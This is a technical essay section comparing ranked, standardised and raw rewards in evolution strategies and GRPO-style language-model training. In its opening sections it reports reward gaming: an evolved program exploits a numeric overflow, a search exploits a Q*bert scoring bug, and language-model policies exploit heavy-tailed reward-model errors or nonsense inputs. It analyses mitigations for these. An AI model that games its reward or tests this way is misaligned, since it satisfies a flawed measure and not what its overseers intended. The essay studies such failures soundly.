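Selection can also exploit a numerical glitch. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Robert Feldt used simulated evolution in 1997 to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Some evolved programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and wrapped around to zero. The simulator then registered almost no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the program received a perfect score. The fault recurred whenever a program braked hard enough, so selection could favor programs that triggered it. Limiting the score would not have helped, since a perfect score was within the permitted range.

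### A bug in Q*bert

In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiments, an order-based search clearly exploited a flaw. In each generation, 798 perturbed copies of a neural network played one game each. The algorithm sorted them by game score and moved the parameters to a weighted average of the best 50. The weights were logarithmic and fixed in advance, with 8.2% for the best copy and 6.8% for the second best, so the best copy had the same influence whether it won by ten points or half a million.

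On the game Q\*bert, this search found a previously unknown bug. Lehman and colleagues report that after the network completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game failed to advance to the next level. The platforms blinked, and the player collected a huge number of points while wandering around. The exploit raised the best known score for a learning algorithm from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

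Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on the game for the equivalent of five hours each. In 30 test games, their mean scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The standard deviation for the highest-scoring network was 433,050, which suggests that it triggered the bug in only some games. The fixed weights did not prevent the exploit, because a copy that found the bug still ranked at or near the top.

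The search succeeded at the task the researchers had set, which was to maximise the game score. But the score was a flawed measure of skilful play, and sorting the scores cannot reveal that flaw.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the language model close to responses that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty may fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

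They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a policy whose average reward exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the reference model is as small as one likes. The construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, while the KL divergence is roughly

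$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Suppose that rewards exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead earns more than a million once in 100,000 responses also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value of this policy's responses is practically the same as before training.

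Limiting each response's reward removes this loophole. For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality caps the gain in the average at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 can therefore improve its win rate against the reference model by at most 0.012. The policy in the example improves it by about 0.000005, because it changes only one response in 100,000.

The limit has to apply to each reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward makes the problem worse, because a rare, enormous reward can still bring the bounded average close to its upper limit, and the KL penalty then favours the policy that does this with the least change. Ranking avoids this by limiting each response's score separately.

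Even with a limit on each response's score, the KL coefficient must be large enough to keep training from making a rare exploit common. Under the formula for two responses in the previous section, training with linear ranks multiplies the odds of the top-scoring response by $\exp(2/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a top-scoring exploit that occurs once in a million responses becomes about seven times as common. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so nearly every response becomes the exploit.

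Limiting rewards also has a drawback when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

It is uncertain how often reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but were harder to classify for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is fair evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although a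 stronger search might have found higher scores.

### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. But experiments by Leo Gao and others in 2023 found that true quality eventually declines as training on a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the true value were not independent in those experiments, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

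To test whether the problem was specific to KL divergence, they analysed another optimisation method that keeps only the responses scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. The outcome depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking them first would change nothing. The table shows the average true value of the selected responses when true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is independent of true value and is either standard normal or heavy-tailed, as in the example above.

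| Fraction selected | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, stricter selection eventually picks the responses with the largest errors, almost regardless of their true value. Limiting the scores cannot prevent this, because the same responses stay at the top. A single update on a group of eight responses applies only mild selection, but training repeats it thousands of times.

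In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the tail of the gap between a measure and the true goal determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. Their analysis, like the table, treats the gap as independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They showed that when the goal and the gap are jointly normal and the goal varies more, selecting for a high measure keeps raising the goal, even if the goal and the gap are correlated.

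In the heavy-tailed example, large errors in the score tend to occur where the goal is low. The average goal among candidates that score above $m$ falls toward zero in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail, so the goal falls faster with a lighter tail as $m$ rises. The fraction of candidates that score above $m$ falls at the same rate, so for a given fraction selected, the average goal in the limit is the same for every $b$. A rank-based method selects by fraction, so in this example the harm comes from the link between error and goal, regardless of how heavy the tail is.

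### Later experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy tails affect training. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores of a small reward model, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To make the tails heavier, they raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the small model's scores generally kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed.

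The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so linear ranks would give the same updates at every power and remove the added distortion, though Zhang and colleagues did not test them. If the runs used GRPO's usual standardisation, the collapse also shows that limiting the largest weight to $\sqrt{G-1}$ does not prevent it. Raising the eight example scores to the eighth power turns 9.0 into 43 million and 2.1 into 378. Standardising then gives the top response 2.65 and each of the others $-0.38$, which erases the differences among them.

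Zhang and colleagues changed the penalty instead of the scores. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few responses with enormous ratios make it large. For the policy that scores more than a million once in 100,000 responses, the KL divergence is 0.0003 and the Rényi divergence is about 18. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores typically rose and then levelled off.

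In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. The language model's token IDs were fed directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a form of attack in which nonsensical text can earn very high scores. Under a KL penalty, this model's scores kept rising, while the scores from a separate reward model that read the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties again prevented the decline. Ranking would probably help much less here than in the first experiment, because the nonsense would still rank above sensible responses.

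## Stable step sizes and updates that never shrink

Another common argument for ranks is stability, which rests on three claims. First, the learning rate need not be tuned to the scale of the fitness values. Second, updates keep the same strength throughout a run, even when the candidates' scores draw close together. Third, the rule CMA-ES uses to adapt its step size $\sigma$ relies on weights known in advance, which ranks provide. Standardised rewards do nearly as well as ranks on all three counts, and in language-model training an update that never shrinks can be a fault.

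### The learning rate and the scale of fitness

With raw fitness, the right learning rate depends on the scale of the scores. Ranking and standardising both remove this dependence.

The best learning rate still depends on the problem. Wierstra and colleagues ran a rank-based natural evolution strategy with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.5 on two ten-dimensional functions. The higher rate worked better on a simple bowl but failed on the Rosenbrock function, which has a long, curved valley. They therefore added a method that adjusts the rate during a run. It reweights the current generation's candidates to estimate whether a rate 1.5 times as high would have produced better candidates. If a statistical test supports the higher rate, the algorithm raises the rate by 10%. Otherwise, it moves the rate a tenth of the way back to its starting value. On the Rosenbrock function, the rate rose as the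 search entered the valley, fell along the valley floor and rose again near the optimum. These results weaken the team's 2008 claim that ranks remove the need to adjust the learning rate carefully during a run.

Ranking also does not remove one cause of unstable steps. With an ordinary gradient, the update of the mean is proportional to $1/\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks near an optimum, the updates get longer and the search overshoots. Wierstra and colleagues note that a lower learning rate or a larger population only delays this. They instead multiply the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix, which works the same way whether or not the algorithm ranks the scores.

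### Cumulative step-size adaptation

Rank weights are the same far from the optimum and close to it, but the search has to take smaller steps as it gets closer. On a simple bowl-shaped function in $n$ dimensions, Hansen calculates that the step size $\sigma$ must fall by a factor of about 1.28 for every $n$ fitness evaluations to make the fastest progress. CMA-ES instead uses its recent moves to adjust $\sigma$.

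After each generation it takes the move of the mean, divides it by $\sigma$, and rescales it by $C^{-1/2}$ so that all directions count equally. It then adds the result to a fading sum of earlier moves, called the evolution path:

$$p \leftarrow (1-c_\sigma)\,p + \sqrt{c_\sigma(2-c_\sigma)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\,C^{-1/2}\,\frac{m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}.$$

The constant $c_\sigma$ determines how quickly old moves lose weight in the path. If the moves mostly point the same way, the path is long, and fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance. If the moves cancel out, the path is short and the steps are too large.

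To decide what counts as long, CMA-ES compares the path with the one that random scores would produce. With random scores, a weighted average of the candidates' steps has a variance of $1/\mu_{\text{eff}}$ in each direction, and the factor $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}}$ restores it to 1. Because $(1-c_\sigma)^2 + c_\sigma(2-c_\sigma) = 1$, adding the new move to the faded path keeps the variance at 1. The path is then a standard normal vector in every generation, with an average length $L$ of about $\sqrt{n}$. The step size changes according to

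$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p\|}{L}-1\right)\right),$$

where $d_\sigma$ damps the change.

For ten parameters and the default population of ten, $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.2, $c_\sigma$ is 0.28, $d_\sigma$ is 1.28 and $L$ is 3.08. If moves of typical length all point the same way, the path approaches 2.5 times its random length and $\sigma$ grows by 38% per generation. If the moves alternate between opposite directions, the path shrinks to 0.41 times that length and $\sigma$ falls by 12% per generation.

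Hansen makes it a design requirement that the expected values of $m$, $C$ and $\log\sigma$ stay unchanged when the scores are unrelated to the candidates. Otherwise, whenever the scores provide little guidance, an upward drift in $\sigma$ could make the search diverge and a downward drift could make it converge prematurely. Because the requirement applies to $\log\sigma$, the average of $\sigma$ rises slightly under random scores. Hansen adds that a controlled upward bias can help on noisy problems but makes it harder to decide when to stop.

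Fixed rank weights keep $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ constant, which is convenient here but not necessary. If the scores are random, weights computed from raw fitness are also independent of the candidates' positions, so an algorithm could compute $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ from the actual weights after each generation and the path would still be a standard normal vector. But $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ could then change abruptly. Weights proportional to the eight example scores, which run from 9.0 down to 0.6, give a $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ of 3.7. If the top score were 90, $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ would be 1.2, and the mean would move almost all the way to a single candidate.

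### Raw and standardised fitness near an optimum

The strongest theoretical evidence for updates that don't shrink comes from an analysis of quadratic functions. Beyer's *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* considers an $N$-dimensional normal search distribution that follows the natural gradient. It assumes an infinite population and infinitely small steps, which turns the algorithm into differential equations for the mean and the covariance matrix.

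With raw fitness, the distance to the optimum eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is time. With the rank weights that Arnold derived for fast progress on a bowl, the distance falls in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(-t\sqrt{2/N}\right).$$

If the algorithm instead gives equal weight to the best half of the candidates and none to the rest, the distance falls as $\exp(-2t/\sqrt{\pi N})$, so reaching a given distance takes about 25% longer.

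Suppose the search distribution already has the right shape and is sized so that, under raw fitness, the distance at time $t$ is exactly $1/(1+t)$ of its starting value. Reducing the distance tenfold then takes 9 units of time, a hundredfold 99, and a thousandfold 999. With Arnold's weights in ten dimensions, each tenfold reduction takes about 5.1 units. The time units of the two rules are not directly comparable, since the scale of the fitness affects the speed under raw scores. In any units, though, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before under raw fitness, and the same time as the one before under Arnold's weights.

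Fitness differences between candidates shrink toward zero as the search distribution approaches the optimum. Updates based on raw scores therefore keep getting weaker, in addition to the moves getting shorter as the distribution narrows. Dividing the scores by the current standard deviation of fitness corrects the weakening caused by the smaller fitness differences.

This division, not the ranking, is what Beyer credits for the faster convergence. In an infinite population, Arnold's weight for a candidate is the point on a standard normal distribution that has the same quantile as the candidate's fitness. If the fitness values are themselves normally distributed, that point is

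$$\frac{f - \operatorname{mean}(f)}{\operatorname{std}(f)},$$

the ordinary standardised fitness. Beyer even proposed a natural evolution strategy that standardises fitness and doesn't rank it. Fitness is exactly normal on a linear function, and approximately normal on a high-dimensional quadratic that has no few dominant directions. The analysis assumes exact fitness values, so every difference between candidates is real, however small.

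Rank weights alone do not keep the search distribution at a sensible size. On a linear slope, an algorithm should keep moving and preferably speed up. Beyer shows that if the algorithm selects more than half of the candidates with equal weights, the covariance shrinks exponentially and the search stops prematurely. If it selects fewer than half, the covariance grows exponentially. With Arnold's weights, the covariance stays constant.

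The $1/t$ law does not carry over to language-model training, which normally uses ordinary gradients. In Beyer's equations, the mean approaches the optimum exponentially fast when raw fitness is combined with the ordinary gradient. That combination fails instead because the covariance matrix decreases by a constant amount per unit of time until it is no longer valid. This failure does not apply to a language model, which has no such matrix.

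Ollivier and colleagues derived a more general limit on how far one natural-gradient update can move the search distribution. For a large population and a small step $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le \frac{\delta^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(w),$$

where the variance is that of the weighting curve over quantiles from 0 to 1. The proof uses only the variance of the weights. Standardised scores, with a variance of 1, therefore have the same kind of limit, while the limit for raw scores changes with the scores. Actual moves may be much shorter. Ollivier and colleagues give the example of a rapidly varying wave, where good and bad candidates lie in every direction and the moves toward the good ones largely cancel. Constant weights thus guarantee a maximum for the move but not a minimum.

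### Scale in language-model training

GRPO's standardised rewards are already independent of the scale of the scores, so ranking adds nothing here.

The usual optimiser, Adam or a close variant, makes constant factors even less important. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Doubling every gradient in a run doubles both quantities, so the step stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. So even with raw rewards, the overall scale matters mostly through the KL penalty.

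Let $R$ be the gradient of the reward term and $K$ the gradient of the KL divergence. If the advantages are $s$ times as large, the total gradient becomes

$$sR - \beta K = s\left(R - \frac{\beta}{s}K\right).$$

Adam cancels the factor $s$ in front of the bracket but not the one inside it. Larger advantages therefore have the same effect as a smaller penalty coefficient. In groups of two, Choi and colleagues' ranked advantages are twice as large as standardised rewards, so ranking halves the effective value of $\beta$.

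For larger groups, the factor depends on the distribution of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed and a response's gradient varies, on average, in proportion to its score, then in groups of eight, linear ranks between 2 and $-2$ make the expected reward gradient about 25% longer than standardised rewards do. A KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04 then works like one of 0.032, so a fair comparison of the two methods would have to adjust $\beta$ or compare models at the same KL divergence.

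### Two theorems on gradient length

Choi and colleagues argue that ranking produces larger gradients in small groups and better-controlled gradients in large groups, and they support each claim with a theorem.

The theorem for small groups considers one prompt and leaves out the clipping and the KL penalty. It splits the gradient into its expected value, given the advantages, and a random remainder. The random parts of the individual responses' gradients are assumed to be uncorrelated and to have the same mean squared length $v$. The remainder then has a mean squared length of

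$$\frac{v}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2.$$

For standardised rewards the average squared advantage is exactly 1. For ranked advantages between 2 and $-2$ it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 4 for groups of two, 1.71 for groups of eight, and close to 1.33 for very large groups. These figures are for squared length. In groups of eight, the remainder itself is about 1.31 times as long.

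The theorem only weakly supports ranking, because it covers just the noise in the gradient. The ratio also comes from the choice of 2 and $-2$ as end points. If the ranks ran from 1.53 to $-1.53$ in groups of eight, the average squared advantage would be 1 and the difference would disappear. With normally distributed scores, ranking increases the norm of the noise by 31% and the norm of the expected gradient by only 25%, so the signal is slightly weaker relative to the noise. That is a small loss in exchange for less sensitivity to outliers, but it isn't a gain in stability.

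Choi and colleagues connect the longer gradients to faster movement away from the reference model. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\mathsf T}F g,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. A gradient that is 1.31 times as long in the same direction causes 1.71 times the divergence. In their summarisation experiments the KL divergence did rise faster with ranks. Under plain gradient steps the formula could explain this, but Adam would cancel a constant increase in length. In that case the weaker relative KL penalty is a more likely explanation.

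For large groups, Choi and colleagues assume that each response's gradient has length at most $B$. Ranked advantages never exceed 2 in size, so the average gradient has length at most $2B$. For standardised rewards with light tails, they derive an upper bound on this length that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log G}$, where $G$ is the group size, and they conclude that GRPO's gradient norm tends to grow with $G$.

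That conclusion does not follow, because their bound treats every response as if it had the largest advantage in the group. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter one. If $X_i$ is the gradient of response $i$, then

$$\left\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_iX_i\right\| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \|X_i\|^2} \le B$$

for standardised rewards, whatever the group size and however heavy the tails. The same argument gives $1.31B$ for ranks in groups of eight. Both methods therefore keep the gradient bounded, and standardising has the lower bound.

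### Full-sized updates from nearly equal responses

The more serious difference between evolution strategies and language-model training appears when candidates are nearly equal. If eight responses to a prompt score within 0.01 points of each other, linear ranks still give the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst an advantage of $-2$.

The table shows the typical size (root mean square) of the weights in a group of eight for different standard deviations of the scores.

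| Treatment of scores | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.01 | All scores equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Standardised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranked, ties averaged | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Ranked, ties broken arbitrarily | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

When all of a prompt's rewards are equal, standardising them gives zero only because a small constant is added to the denominator. If a batch contains two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the second prompt contributes half of the squared noise in the update under standardising or ranking, compared with 0.01% under mean-centring.

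Whether the amplification is harmful depends on whether the small differences are real. In Beyer's analysis they are, and amplifying them makes convergence fast. Choi and colleagues argue similarly for language models that ranks "amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences". But ranks amplify unreliable differences just as much. *WildReward* finds that a reward model is less accurate on pairs with small margins, which suggests that near-ties are often unreliable.

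Mean-centring helps when the reward model gives similar scores to responses of similar quality, but it is only a partial answer. Suppose the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the reward model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and their correlation with true quality is only 0.10. The problem can't be detected from that one group's scores, so mean-centring gives the errors substantial weight too.

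Changing $\sigma$ in response to nearly equal candidates only sometimes works. When the search circles an optimum and the differences are real, successive moves cancel, so the evolution path becomes short and $\sigma$ falls. But if noise alone determines the order, $\log\sigma$ has no tendency to fall, by design. The mean then wanders, typically by about $6\sigma$ in each coordinate over 100 generations if $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 2.6$ and $\sigma$ is constant. Hansen acknowledges that path-length control fails to find nearly optimal step sizes on very noisy functions.

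For noisy problems, Hansen suggests sampling with a larger $\sigma$ and moving the mean by a fraction of the usual amount. The larger $\sigma$ spreads the candidates further apart, which makes their true fitness differences easier to detect, and the fraction offsets it so that the mean moves as far as before. Language-model training could imitate this by sampling responses at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. But the responses would come from a different distribution from the one being trained, so the update would need a correction.

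Adam does a little of what cumulative step-size adaptation does. With its usual setting, its running average of the gradient gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1. If a parameter's gradient keeps the same sign and size, Adam moves the parameter by the full learning rate at each step. If the gradient is pure noise, the typical move is about 23% of the learning rate. Adam doesn't shrink its moves further if the noise continues, whereas CMA-ES can reduce $\sigma$ by another 12% in every generation while its moves keep cancelling. Adam also works on the gradient summed over prompts, so it has no information about which prompts contributed the noise.

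### Ways to let the updates shrink

Learning-rate decay is the simplest substitute for a shrinking $\sigma$. If the updates are independent noise, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero reduces the total drift to 58% of what a constant rate would produce over the same number of steps. But the schedule doesn't depend on the scores, so it slows learning on prompts with large, reliable score differences as much as on prompts with none.

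Skipping groups with little spread in their scores acts on individual prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is easy to decide which groups to skip, because a group of all-correct or all-wrong responses contains no comparison to learn from. Some training methods drop such groups and sample other prompts to fill the batch. With a reward model, someone has to choose a minimum spread. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a threshold of 0.2 points between the best and worst responses corresponds to a 55% preference for the best over the worst. Such a threshold depends on the scale of the scores, which ranking was meant to remove, and is only meaningful if that scale is similar for every prompt.

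CMA-ES makes a similar compromise. Its updates do not depend on the size of fitness differences, but one of Hansen's recommended stopping rules does. The rule ends the run when recent fitness values differ by less than a tolerance, with $10^{-12}$ as a cautious first guess.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length. Each prompt then influences the update in proportion to the spread of its rewards, so near-ties have little effect and no threshold is needed to exclude them. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which Dr. GRPO avoids. For example, a prompt with one correct answer out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a prompt with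 four, so the division enlarges the first prompt's advantages about 1.5 times as much as the second's.

Under Dr. GRPO's weighting, a prompt whose reward-model scores spread ten times as widely gets ten times the influence, even if the reward model is overconfident on that kind of prompt. One extreme score can also dominate the whole batch, not just its own group. A compromise would be to rank the responses within each group and multiply the resulting weights by the spread of the group's scores, up to some maximum. An outlier would then have a limited effect, and groups with nearly tied scores would have little influence. But the method would no longer be invariant to rescaling each prompt's scores separately, and someone would have to choose the maximum.

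### Ties

Exact ties are a separate problem, because equal scores have no order. Hansen's sample code for CMA-ES checks whether the best candidate's fitness equals that of the candidate 70% of the way down the ranking. If it does, the code increases $\sigma$, by a factor of about 1.5 in the ten-parameter example, so that the search can leave the flat region. Hansen prefers to stop the run and reconsider the formulation of the objective.

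Ollivier and colleagues average the weights of tied candidates. When all the candidates tie, this makes the update zero, provided that the weights sum to zero. The CMA-ES weights for the mean sum to one, so the mean still moves to the centre of the sample. With eight candidates, this random move has a variance of $0.125\sigma^2$ per coordinate, compared with $0.38\sigma^2$ without averaging.

For right-or-wrong rewards, averaging has a surprising result. Suppose that $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. With ranks from 2 to $-2$, the averaged advantages are

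$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2(G-k)}{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{2k}{G-1}.$$

Both equal the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $2G/(G-1)$. So for a fixed group size, ranking with averaged ties matches Dr. GRPO's mean-centring up to a constant factor.

The table shows the expected strength of the update in large groups, measured as the push on the log-odds of a correct answer.

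| Success rate | Mean-centred | Standardised | Ranked, ties averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.020 |

With averaged ties, ranked updates do shrink as the model masters a prompt, and they shrink faster than standardised ones.

Breaking ties arbitrarily adds noise but leaves the expected update the same, as long as the order is unrelated to the responses' content. If five of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get 2.00, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29 and $-0.29$, so the update discourages one of them. Averaging the weights of tied responses instead gives each correct response 0.86 and each wrong one $-1.43$. Tie-breaking accounts for 29% of the total squared weight in this group, and would account for all of it if all eight responses were correct. A model with a 99% success rate gets all eight correct 92% of the time,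 and those groups would contribute only noise.

Arbitrary tie-breaking also introduces a bias if the order of the responses is related to their content. For example, a program that sorts the responses by length before ranking them could reward length whenever scores tie.

Choi and colleagues do not specify a rule for ties, but this matters little for their main experiments because reward-model scores are rarely exactly equal. Ties are most likely when the model generates the same text more than once in a group. Breaking these ties arbitrarily is harmless at the first gradient step because identical responses have identical gradients, so only the sum of their weights affects the update.

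## Evolutionary search guided by learned rankings and human preferences

Most of the evolution strategies discussed so far measure fitness and then convert the measurements to ranks. In some older work, the ranking came from a trained model or from people's comparisons, which makes that work the closest precedent for ranking reward-model scores. The learned ranking worked well mainly because the researchers kept checking it against the true fitness near the current search point.

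### A surrogate that learns only the order

When each fitness evaluation needs a long simulation, an optimiser can save time with a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the candidates evaluated so far. Most surrogates predict fitness values by regression. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag objected in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates* (2010) that regression destroys the invariance of CMA-ES to monotone transformations of the fitness function. For example, a quadratic model can fit a quadratic fitness function exactly but not its fourth root, although the two functions have the same contours. The regression errors can then change the order of new candidates and therefore the path of the search.

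Their surrogate, a ranking support vector machine, learns from the order alone. Sort the $N$ evaluated candidates from the best, $x_1$, to the worst, $x_N$. The model gives each candidate a score $F(x) = \langle w, \Phi(x)\rangle$, where $\Phi$ turns the candidate into a list of features, and training minimises

$$\frac12\|w\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} C_i\,\max\!\big(0,\ 1 - [F(x_i) - F(x_{i+1})]\big).$$

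Each candidate should outscore the next by at least 1, and the objective adds a penalty of $C_i$ per unit of shortfall. $C_i$ is largest at the top of the ranking, where mistakes do the most harm. The first term favours smoother functions. The model uses the current CMA-ES covariance matrix to measure how similar two candidates are, so it adapts to the local shape of the problem.

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss depends only on differences between scores. But it sets the same target gap for every adjacent pair, whether the two fitness values differ by 0.1 or 6.9. Unlike a reward model's gaps, the gaps in $F$ therefore don't estimate any quantity, so CMA-ES loses little by ignoring them.

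### True evaluations in every generation

Loshchilov and colleagues considered it risky to replace the true function entirely, because nothing limits the surrogate's errors outside its training data. In each generation, their algorithm draws 500 provisional candidates and ranks them with the surrogate. It then selects the population from them at random, strongly favouring high ranks, because taking only the top candidates would remove the variety that CMA-ES needs to adapt its covariance matrix. The algorithm evaluates about a third of the population with the true function (3 of 10 candidates in ten dimensions, 5 of 15 in forty), always including the candidate the surrogate ranks highest. These results can be used to train the next surrogate.

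The table shows how many times fewer true evaluations each method needed than plain CMA-ES. The regression surrogate fits local quadratic models.

| Fitness function | Dimensions | Ranking surrogate | Regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwefel (quadratic) | 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Fourth root of Schwefel | 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Rosenbrock (curved valley) | 8 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Ackley (bumpy, one main peak) | 20 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
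| Rastrigin (many local peaks) | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The first two rows support the invariance argument. Taking the fourth root halves the regression surrogate's advantage but does not reduce the ranking surrogate's. On the original quadratic function, however, regression is twice as efficient, because the fitness values are exact and the model has the right form to use them, while ranking ignores the sizes of the gaps between them. In 16 dimensions, regression's speed-up on this function is 8.2, against 2.3 for ranking.

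The ranking surrogate made CMA-ES worse on Rastrigin, where 30% of runs succeeded with it, compared with 75% without it. Loshchilov and colleagues suspect that the surrogate hastened premature convergence. On the other functions, its speed-ups ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 and mostly shrank beyond ten dimensions.

### Deciding when a surrogate has expired

Two years later, Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, let the surrogate's measured accuracy decide how long to trust it. CMA-ES now runs on the surrogate alone for several generations, then evaluates one whole generation with the true function. The error $E$ is the share of pairs among these new candidates that the surrogate puts in the wrong order, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. After smoothing $E$ over time, the algorithm uses the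 next surrogate for

$$\left\lfloor 20\cdot\frac{0.45 - E}{0.45}\right\rfloor$$

generations, or not at all if $E$ is 0.45 or more. An error of 10% allows 15 generations and an error of 30% allows 6. The training data also move with the search, since each surrogate learns from the most recent evaluations, by default about 240 of them in ten dimensions.

This reduced the number of true evaluations by a factor of 2 to 3 on single-peak functions. A broader test, *Black-box optimization benchmarking of IPOP-saACM-ES and BIPOP-saACM-ES*, found 2- to 4-fold improvements on 8 of 24 problems.

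Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, it can switch between surrogates and the true function without converting scores, even though each new surrogate has its own arbitrary scale. Ranking cannot correct a wrong order, so the algorithm monitors $E$.

### Racing to a reliable ranking

When fitness is the average result of a random process, even the true fitness function may rank candidates in the wrong order after a few trials. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) uses CMA-ES to search for control policies and varies the number of trial episodes per policy. Its procedure, called a race, keeps a confidence interval around each policy's average return and stops testing a policy once the intervals show whether it belongs among the best.

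In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues noticed that CMA-ES uses only the ranking that the race produces, not the returns themselves. A race could therefore compare episodes directly, without numerical rewards. This is useful in medicine, for example, where any number assigned to a patient's death is arbitrary.

In their version, policy X beats policy Y if people or a rule would more often prefer an episode of X to one of Y than the reverse. Because such preferences can form cycles, the race ranks each policy by how many of the others it beats. It runs $n$ episodes of each policy, compares all $n^2$ pairs of episodes, and records the share $\hat s$ that X wins. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true win rate $s$ satisfies

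$$|\hat s - s| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When this interval excludes one half, the race has decided between the two policies and stops comparing them. It also stops once it has determined whether each policy belongs in the selected group.

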